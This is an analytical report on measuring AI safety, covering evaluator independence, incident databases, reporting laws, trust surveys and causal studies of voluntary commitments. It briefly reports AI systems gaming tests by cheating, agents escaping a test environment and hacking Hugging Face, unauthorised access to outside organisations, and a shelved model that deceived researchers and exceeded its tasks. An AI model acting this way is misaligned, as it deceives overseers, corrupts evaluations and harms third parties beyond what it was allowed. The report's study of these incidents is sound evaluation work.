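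An outside evaluator's independence depends on its arrangements with developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees, and METR will publish its results. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, and it has a written policy on such conflicts of interest.

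The two public series of tests on cheating show how much replication is still missing. In AISI's tests in July, all three OpenAI models had higher cheating rates than both Anthropic models. In Gray Swan's tests in December, OpenAI's models had the lowest rates. These models were newer, so OpenAI may have improved its training in between. But the tasks, rules and graders were also different, and nobody can separate these explanations without running the old models on the new test or the new models on the old one.

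Official test series can also be interrupted. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents took sustained action against real people during a test, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its work, with tighter controls on agents' internet access. The controls were clearly necessary, but they could also lower the rate of cheating, because searching the internet for solutions was one of the common ways to cheat. A reader comparing results from before and after might wrongly attribute a lower rate to better models.

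### Why governments can't easily claim the credit

Even if testers solved all these problems and proved that a new model fails half as often as the last one, a government that had signed the OECD AI Principles would have little reason to take credit for the improvement.

People in many countries use the same model, so all 46 adherents to the Principles could point to the same improvement, whether they had a large testing institute or had done nothing since signing. Governments that never signed could point to it too. Comparing a country with its neighbour, as in the example of the medicine assistants, would not help either, because a test of the model gives both countries the same rate when they use the same version.

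The developer may also have improved the model for commercial reasons, to keep its own voluntary commitments, or to comply with laws in California or the European Union. A falling failure rate does not show which of these was responsible.

The British government has a better claim than most to credit for improving AI systems, because AISI reports specific weaknesses to developers. A published, dated record of a weakness, the developer's fix and a successful retest would connect a government activity to a change in a system. Evaluators would still need to ask whether the developer would have found the weakness without help, and how soon. Even then, the credit would go to a testing institute that Britain chose to fund, and a country that had only signed the same declaration could not share in it.

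## Incident records and surveys

Tests show how AI systems behave under examination, but most evidence of the harm they cause in use comes from news coverage. The OECD and several research groups search this coverage for AI incidents (events where AI led to harm). Governments have also begun to require incident reports from some companies, and pollsters ask people and businesses what they have experienced.

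### How the main databases find and count incidents

The OECD's AI incident monitor is almost entirely automatic, and the OECD does not verify the news articles it uses. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day have some connection with AI. Language models discard the irrelevant ones and sort the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where AI could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

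On 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a total of about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The total sometimes falls. In September, it was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated the 14th, but about 17,048 on the OECD's page when the newest entry was dated the 16th. This may be because the OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the current method.

Of the 16 newest entries on 10 November, the models had labelled ten as incidents and six as hazards. The incidents included a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, and Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. They also included an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department's website. Claude is made by Anthropic. The breach happened in June, but the entry dates from November, when the prime minister responded by announcing an AI safety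 regulator. The hazards included a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. They also included Norway's restrictions on new data centres, so a government can add to its country's hazard count by regulating AI.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. The database also accepts near misses, so some of its "incidents" are events that the OECD would call hazards.

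Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July lists 148 new incidents, the last of them number 1,618. The numbering in Atherton's earlier roundup implies 109 in the previous three months, so the database grew 36 per cent faster. But at least 15 of the new incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around the country's election and then searched the local press for older cases. Without those 15, the increase would be 22 per cent. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Some of the incidents also happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest from 2021.

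The people who run the two databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsolved questions, because if the same model fails in the same way in a thousand hospitals, that could be one incident or a thousand.

### How reports can triple while AI becomes safer

Nearly every count of AI incidents is rising. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database's count grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The AGILE Index, the country ranking that bases an eighth of its score on reported incidents, found that documented incidents roughly doubled in 2024. A doubling could mean that AI became twice as dangerous, that people used it twice as much, or that journalists became twice as likely to report its failures.

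The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harm reported}$$

In this invented example, all three change between one year and the next.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 300 |
| Share that reaches a database | 10% | 20% |
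| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million uses | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Reports triple, although each use has become half as risky. The total amount of harm rises too, but only by 50 per cent.

The last row shows that exposure figures alone would not solve the problem. Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the number of uses would show no change, because the improvement in reporting cancels out the improvement in safety. To see that the risk has halved, an analyst would also need to know what share of harmful events reaches the database, which nobody records.

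The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of all AI news. On the monitor's page, it reports that this share has fallen, while OECD researchers described it as stable in an earlier presentation. The measure adjusts for the media's growing interest in AI, but the amount of AI news is a poor proxy for how much AI is used. A hundred articles about an AI company's stock market flotation would lower the share without making anyone safer. The working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a wave of stories about deepfakes can make privacy violations appear to decline even if there are just as many of them.

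### Estimating a rate from public data

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harm from exposure in a real case. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans turned to them for support, and how this changed between 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same was true of other chatbots and multiplied this share by the estimated number of American users, which grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's published rates of undesirable answers in difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that the share of such answers was 60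 per cent until July 2025 and had fallen to 8 per cent by the end of that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad answers rose by two thirds, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Allowing for errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues calculated a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent probability that both had grown. In the remaining cases, the change was too small to classify.

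The direction of this result is more believable than the totals. OpenAI measured bad answers in conversations it chose for their difficulty, and ordinary ones probably go better, so four million may be far too high. The evidence of improvement also comes entirely from the company's own figures. Google had published nothing comparable by May 2026, and apps with invented characters, which are popular with teenagers, may have improved less or not at all.

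The same study shows how misleading a database's raw counts can be on a question like this. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 in the OECD's monitor and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Better exposure figures exist for a few kinds of AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses official Californian records of how many miles driverless cars travel. It also corrects for delays in reporting, which otherwise make the latest months look safer than they were, and uses Google searches to detect periods of unusually high public attention. Even with good records, rare harms take a long time to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that demonstrating a difference in severe crashes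 takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### What the news leaves out

Journalists write about events that are sudden, shocking and easy to describe. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harms which build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely lead to a single event that a newspaper could report. None of the records contains a child's own account, because every account came from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies.

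Databases that rely mainly on English-language news also miss many incidents elsewhere, as the Kosovo cases show. The 15 incidents found there came from reading local news and did not reflect new harm. A country ranking that penalised reported incidents would still have lowered Kosovo's score because of this research.

Well-known companies attract more coverage too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of incidents and corporate disclosures, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both have enormous numbers of users and constant press attention, so these counts are weak evidence of whose products are more dangerous. Companies that are open about their failures can look worse for the same reason. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who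 publishes, and that organisations rarely report the safeguards that worked.

Most counts also give every incident the same weight, regardless of severity. In the agent registry, a coordinated attack is one record no matter how many victims it had. If a country had 100 minor incidents one year, and 60 minor incidents and five fatal ones the next, the total would fall by 35 per cent, although most people would consider the second year much worse. Analysts could report deaths, serious injuries and financial losses separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by severity, since there are too many for people to read carefully. However, a news story may not contain enough detail for a person or a model to judge how badly someone was hurt.

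Incident databases are valuable for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm is possible, and a hundred similar cases can show a developer which safeguard to build. The number of genuine incidents on record is also a minimum for the true number of harmful events.

### Why aviation can calculate a rate

Airlines have a complete count of both accidents and flights, and AI companies have no equivalent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recorded 95 accidents to scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. More flying cannot explain an increase in this rate, and better reporting probably can't either, because accidents to airliners are hard to conceal.

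Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft accident happens must investigate it, solely to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. The accident rate comes from this compulsory system. Pilots and other staff can also report lesser problems confidentially, and in the United States they have done so through a NASA system since 1976. NASA warns against using these voluntary reports to calculate how common a problem is, for much the same reasons that apply to AI databases.

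AI companies have much less reason to be open. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later they mostly have not (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). He blames liability law, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to that person's lawyers. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements internally, which might make products safer but would give outsiders no data.

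Many companies would also have incomplete records to share. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38 per cent of the incidents.

### Common forms and legal duties

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, a standard form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. They include what happened, the type and severity of the harm, whom it affected and which system was involved. Governments can adopt the form, and the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly to its monitor. If several countries used the form, they could add up their reports. However, the framework creates no duty to report, and the totals would omit any incidents that nobody reported.

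Legal duties exist in the European Union and a few American states. They are narrow, and one of the most important has an uncertain start date.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Unclear |
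| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

It is unclear whether providers must already report incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, so it may formally apply already, but providers may argue that they have no high-risk systems to report on until the postponed rules take effect.

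The legal definitions exclude most of what the databases contain. A "serious incident" under the EU Act involves death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law, so near misses do not count. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of event: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last can be reportable before anyone gets hurt. New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 2027. If a chatbot gave a thousand patients slightly wrong doses, its developer would probably not have to report it in either state.

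These duties have produced no public statistics so far. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the European reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year. Because the duties cover few developers and only severe events, the first summary may well contain a number close to zero. That could mean that the models are safe, that nothing met the definition, or that a company failed to report an incident.

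The first cases in Europe show how much companies and regulators can disagree about what is reportable. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the law required a report that OpenAI filed. The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that in another case, known as RubyGems, the company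 filed no formal report.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. This suggests that it was not receiving complete reports.

### What surveys of public trust measure

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for reports. The largest recent survey on trust in AI is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Sixty-six per cent used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting of AI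 and more worried about it.

About two in five respondents said they had personally experienced or observed harmful effects of AI, such as inaccurate results or misinformation. For *How Do People Feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked more than 3,500 people in Britain a similar question. Of these, 67 per cent said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times, most commonly false information, financial fraud and deepfakes.

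These percentages are much higher than any estimate an incident database could support, and they cover everyday harms that journalists ignore. But they don't measure the number of victims, because someone who scrolls past an obvious deepfake has "encountered" or "observed" a harm just as someone who lost their savings to one has, and millions of people can observe the same fake video.

Public trust is even harder to use as an indicator. Governments often give it as a reason for their AI policies, but a rise in trust doesn't prove that the policies work. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued against this kind of reasoning since her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002). Trust is an attitude towards someone or something, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing and depends on honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill argues that more trust is not a sensible aim,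 because trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him while he defrauded them. People should aim to trust what deserves it and distrust what doesn't, and for this they need evidence that they can check and understand.

A hypothetical survey covers two medicine assistants. Assistant A gives a wrong answer to 1 per cent of questions and assistant B to 10 per cent.

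| | Trust A | Trust B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Second survey | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Neither assistant has improved, but a minister could still announce that trust had risen by 30 points. Patients have stopped distinguishing between the two assistants, perhaps because B now writes as fluently as A. O'Neill would prefer the first result, when patients still distinguished between them.

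More trust can also directly increase harm, because people who trust a system check it less. Suppose an assistant gives seven dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, and half of patients follow its advice without asking a pharmacist. Then 3.5 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations go unchecked. If trust grows and 70 per cent of patients follow the advice without asking, the figure rises by 40 per cent to 4.9, even though the assistant has not changed. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said AI had led them to make mistakes.

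Falling trust is equally ambiguous. The decline between 2022 and 2025 might reflect worse systems, or people who had never used a chatbot might have tried one and discovered that it makes things up. In the second case, their lower trust would be better justified. Surveys would be more informative if researchers asked about particular systems with known error rates and checked whether people trusted the more accurate ones more.

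### Surveys of companies

Surveys of businesses that use AI also provide evidence of failures. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 51 per cent of respondents from organisations that used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported consequences from inaccurate output. EY questioned 975 senior executives in 21 countries for its *Responsible AI Pulse* survey (2025). Ninety-nine per cent said their companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64 per cent said the loss was more than $1 million.

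The two surveys give very different figures, half of companies in McKinsey's and nearly all in EY's. They asked different questions of different people, and EY's large firms have more opportunities to lose money than the smaller ones in McKinsey's sample. The exposure problem also appears within McKinsey's survey, where the companies that got the most value from AI were more likely than others to report certain harms, probably because they used it in more places.

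Survey questions about policies are common but less useful. An executive who says that the company has a responsible-AI policy may not know whether anyone follows it. When EY asked the executives it surveyed to identify the right controls for five AI-related risks, only about 12 per cent did. The consultancies also sell advice on managing these risks, so they benefit if the results alarm their clients. Researchers would learn more by asking a random sample of companies how many AI systems they run, how many failures they recorded in the past year and what each failure cost. Promising confidentiality would also help, because companies might otherwise withhold answers for fear of lawsuits, as McGregor worries.

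### Asking people about harm directly

Criminologists faced a similar problem with police statistics, which include only the crimes that victims report and officers record. Since the 1980s, the Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked a random sample of people whether they experienced particular incidents in the previous 12 months and whether they told the police. Fewer than one in seven fraud cases reach the authorities.

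In 2014, inspectors found that the police had failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Forces improved their record-keeping, and recorded violence rose sharply over the following years. Without the survey, which showed no comparable rise, people would have had good reason to think that the country was becoming much more violent.

A victimisation survey for AI would work the same way. Interviewers would ask about specific events, such as a phone call in which a relative's voice turned out to be fake, or a chatbot's medical advice that made someone ill, rather than about "AI harm". They would then ask when the event happened, how serious it was, and whether the person told a company, regulator or journalist.

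The last question would provide the share of harm that gets reported, which was missing from the worked example. Suppose interviewers question 20,000 people and find that 40 lost money to a cloned voice in the past year, and that eight of those reported it. The estimated reporting rate is 20 per cent, but with so few victims the true rate could be from about 10 to 35 per cent. If a second survey a year later found the same rate while reports doubled, researchers would need to have interviewed many more people to rule out better reporting as the likely explanation.

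Surveys of this kind suit common harms such as fraud, harassment and false information, but they would fail for rare ones. If the 300 harmful events in the worked example had happened to 300 different people in a population of 60 million, a sample of 20,000 would most likely include none of them. A few respondents who misremembered an event, or wrongly blamed AI for it, would outnumber the real victims in the sample.

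Surveys also miss harms that victims don't know about or didn't survive. Someone whom hiring software rejected unfairly may never learn that software was involved. Researchers need employers' records to find unfair rejections, and to find deaths they need doctors and coroners to ask whether the person had been using an AI system.

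## Studies of whether commitments cause change

Even a complete record of the harm AI does would not show whether a commitment had reduced it, because the companies that signed may have planned to take the promised steps anyway. The companies best prepared to meet a commitment also have the least to lose by signing it.

The scores for the White House commitments illustrate the problem. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 24 points more than the eight that signed that September. The gap is nearly four times its standard error (a measure of how much such a figure typically varies by chance), so chance is unlikely to explain it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They considered whether the first group scored higher because it had longer to publish documents, but both groups had had more than 15 months.

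The gap is even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and non-members. The six members averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members comply, but its members are also leading developers of the kind of model the commitments were about. The scores are equally consistent with all of these explanations.

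### Three ways to estimate an effect

Suppose that researchers score companies' safety practices from 0 to 100, before and after some of the companies sign a pledge.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Other companies | 35 | 60 | +25 |

A before-and-after comparison of the signatories credits the pledge with 30 points, although the other companies gained 25 without signing anything. Comparing signatories with non-signatories afterwards gives 10 points, although the signatories were already five points ahead. The calculation used for the medicine assistants and the neighbouring country, known as difference-in-differences, deals with both problems:

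$$(70-40)-(60-35)=5$$

The estimate of five points assumes that without the pledge the signatories would have gained 25 points, as the others did (the parallel trends assumption). Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups gained at similar rates before the pledge. If the signatories had risen from 30 to 40 in the previous period while the others rose from 30 to 35, the signatories were already gaining five points more per period, and the pledge may have had no effect.

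The estimate can also be too low if non-signatories copied the signatories' new practices. If copying accounts for 10 of the 25 points the non-signatories gained, both groups would have gained 15 points without the pledge. The pledge's true effect on the signatories would then be 15 points, three times the estimate.

Early adopters often differ from others before they adopt. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, found that those who took up AI tools early had already been submitting far more code than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each programmer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among programmers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Researchers could use this method to study AI companies, since the companies signed pledges at different dates, but they would need scores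 from before the signatures, and Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

The small number of companies also makes effects hard to detect. If companies' improvements varied as much as the White House scores did, an estimate from groups of seven and eight companies would have a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so an effect of five points would be undetectable.

Finding a suitable comparison group is also hard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes evaluating India's new data protection law, whose main duties start in 2026 and 2027, by comparing Indian firms with similar firms in countries where the rules did not change. But Indian firms are adopting generative AI as the law takes effect, so the comparison firms need to have had the same technology without the regulation. Comparison firms for the AI pledges are scarce because most leading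 developers have signed at least one pledge.

### What researchers have measured about AI rules

There are few causal studies of AI commitments, laws or standards, and those on the EU's AI Act mostly measure its effects on business. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, which the International Monetary Fund distributes, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the Act. Firms with a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns on the announcement. The researchers interpret this as a sign that investors valued experience with EU regulation. The result is evidence that investors expected the law to matter three years before the EU adopted it, but it does not show whether any firm made its AI safer.

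Tomić and Dragičević's *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* uses 4.7 million patent applications to compare innovation before and after three sets of EU rules, including the AI Act. Research on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, often has a similar focus. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' monthly deals with European start-ups fell from around 80 in 2014 to 50 after the law took effect in 2018, while their deals with American start-ups rose from 200 to about 350. Economists can count deals and patents using existing databases, but they would have to collect new figures to find out whether the GDPR improved data protection.

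None of this research provides an effect size for safety. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) provides the closest evidence about conduct. It searched for explicit references to the Act on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, covering 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects, a million discussions and 73 million logged changes. A developer who cites the Act when logging a change provides direct evidence of a motive, which a trend in averages cannot do. However, this method misses developers who changed something because of the law but didn't mention it, and it counts those who cited the law for a change they would have made anyway. Many of the changes may also be to documentation, not to the model.

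Evaluators should consider that a rule may do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire. For example, the developer may do less safety work because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Stronger standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation. The model uses no data, so it shows that harm is possible but not how common it is.

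Better studies of the AI Act are still possible because its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Researchers have a year to record how often those systems fail before then.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have measured the results of voluntary commitments that other industries made decades ago. For example, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, a few years after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

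The codes resembled today's AI pledges. They required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. In its first decade, the association expelled no members for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and products.

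Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, perhaps because they needed a good reputation more. Wang and colleagues suspect the opposite about the White House commitments, so evaluators can't assume that the best companies always sign first.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industry. A before-and-after comparison would still have made the programme look very successful, because the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50 per cent over the period. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. They found no evidence of a benefit and advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm.

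Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good that does not show up when members are compared with non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in a draft of their later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that these results were inconclusive. The comparison of each company with itself over time depended on the few that joined or left after the programme began. King and Lenox had also adjusted for plant size using unreliable production figures, because a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

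Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins the programme but don't otherwise affect the result. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner, Dow Chemical, to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so researchers could compare it with similar plants outside the programme. The method would fail if Dow also copied cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana.

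The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent non-member plants, during a period when plants were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year. This finding is more negative than King and Lenox's.

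The same two economists reached a very different conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. Here their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed would not affect accidents directly. This assumption is debatable, since a company under pressure may replace old equipment that causes both pollution and accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same.

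The programme may therefore have made plants safer but more polluting. This is plausible because an explosion makes the news and damages a company's reputation, while a gradual rise in emissions may go unnoticed. An AI pledge could have a similar effect if companies work hardest to prevent the failures that would embarrass them. Researchers who measured only those failures would judge the pledge a success, even if other harms had increased.

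King and Lenox suspected that a voluntary programme needs well-informed outsiders who can punish members. The nuclear power industry had such a system. Its industry association twice passed its own assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later adopted part of this approach by requiring members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

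This result suggests that outside audits alone may not make AI pledges work. If a code sets no limit on emissions, a company can be certified as following it and still pollute as much as before. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King lists outside checks as one of several conditions for success, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

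### Human rights treaties

Researchers have also compared governments' promises with their later conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties each state had ratified. They rated murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by the state on a five-level scale, using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Their model allowed for each state's wealth, trade, population, level of democracy and past repression.

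States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, but the association was modest. Ratifying all six treaties was associated with less than a third of the shift in repression that went with a one-level difference in past repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that many governments ratify for show, and that ratification can even shield them from outside pressure by making them look legitimate.

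They also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. They explain this by arguing that campaigners can hold a government to its promise even if the promise was insincere. A treaty could therefore do good indirectly even when ratification itself appears useless or harmful.

The most important challenge concerns the measure of repression. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) presents evidence that monitors came to expect more of governments over the years. They looked harder and in more places for abuse, and classified more acts as abuse, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of an earlier study by Fariss. States also ratified more treaties in the same period, so monitors often judged a state with many ratifications by a stricter standard.

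As with AI incidents, recorded abuse can therefore rise while actual abuse falls. After correcting for the stricter monitoring, Fariss found that ratification is associated with more respect for human rights, the reverse of the earlier result. To find where the bias arose, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, later ran an experiment on the people who turn the reports into scores. They found no bias in the scoring, so they attributed the bias to the monitoring and reporting.

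The correction reverses the association but does not prove that treaties work. Governments that respect human rights may be more willing to ratify treaties, the treaties may improve governments' conduct, or both may be true.

The same error could easily occur with AI. Companies that keep a promise to co-operate with outside testers give them more opportunities to find failures, so these companies could appear to have become less safe.

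### When a company gives something up

Without good comparison groups, researchers can study single decisions in which a company gave something up to keep to a standard. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

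This is better evidence than a published framework, because the company gave up something it wanted. How much better depends on how likely the company was to shelve the model anyway. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's safety standard really constrains it. A constrained company would shelve a failing model 90 per cent of the time, and an unconstrained one would do so 30 per cent of the time for other reasons. After hearing that the company has shelved a model, the observer should put the probability that the standard constrains it at

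$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3}=75\%$$

If shelving the model were so expensive that an unconstrained company would do it only 10 per cent of the time, the answer would be 90 per cent.

OpenAI's sacrifice was real but probably not enormous. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models the week before, so it had new products to sell. But OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

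Several other motives could have led to the same decision, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Possible reason for shelving the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It failed a fixed safety standard | A written threshold from before the tests, and a result that missed it |
| Customers would have disliked it | Poor results in customer trials; similar decisions about unreliable but harmless models |
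| OpenAI feared legal trouble | Internal legal advice; a different decision about places without such laws |
| A better model was nearly ready | A development schedule from before the decision |

The commercial motive is a strong rival explanation because the safety problem was also a product defect. Few businesses want an agent that uses their applications without permission. The legal motive is also plausible because California can fine developers for violating their own safety frameworks, and an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face that summer. As for the last motive, Gray Swan was already testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. These motives may have worked together, and a company can sincerely apply a safety standard that also suits its business.

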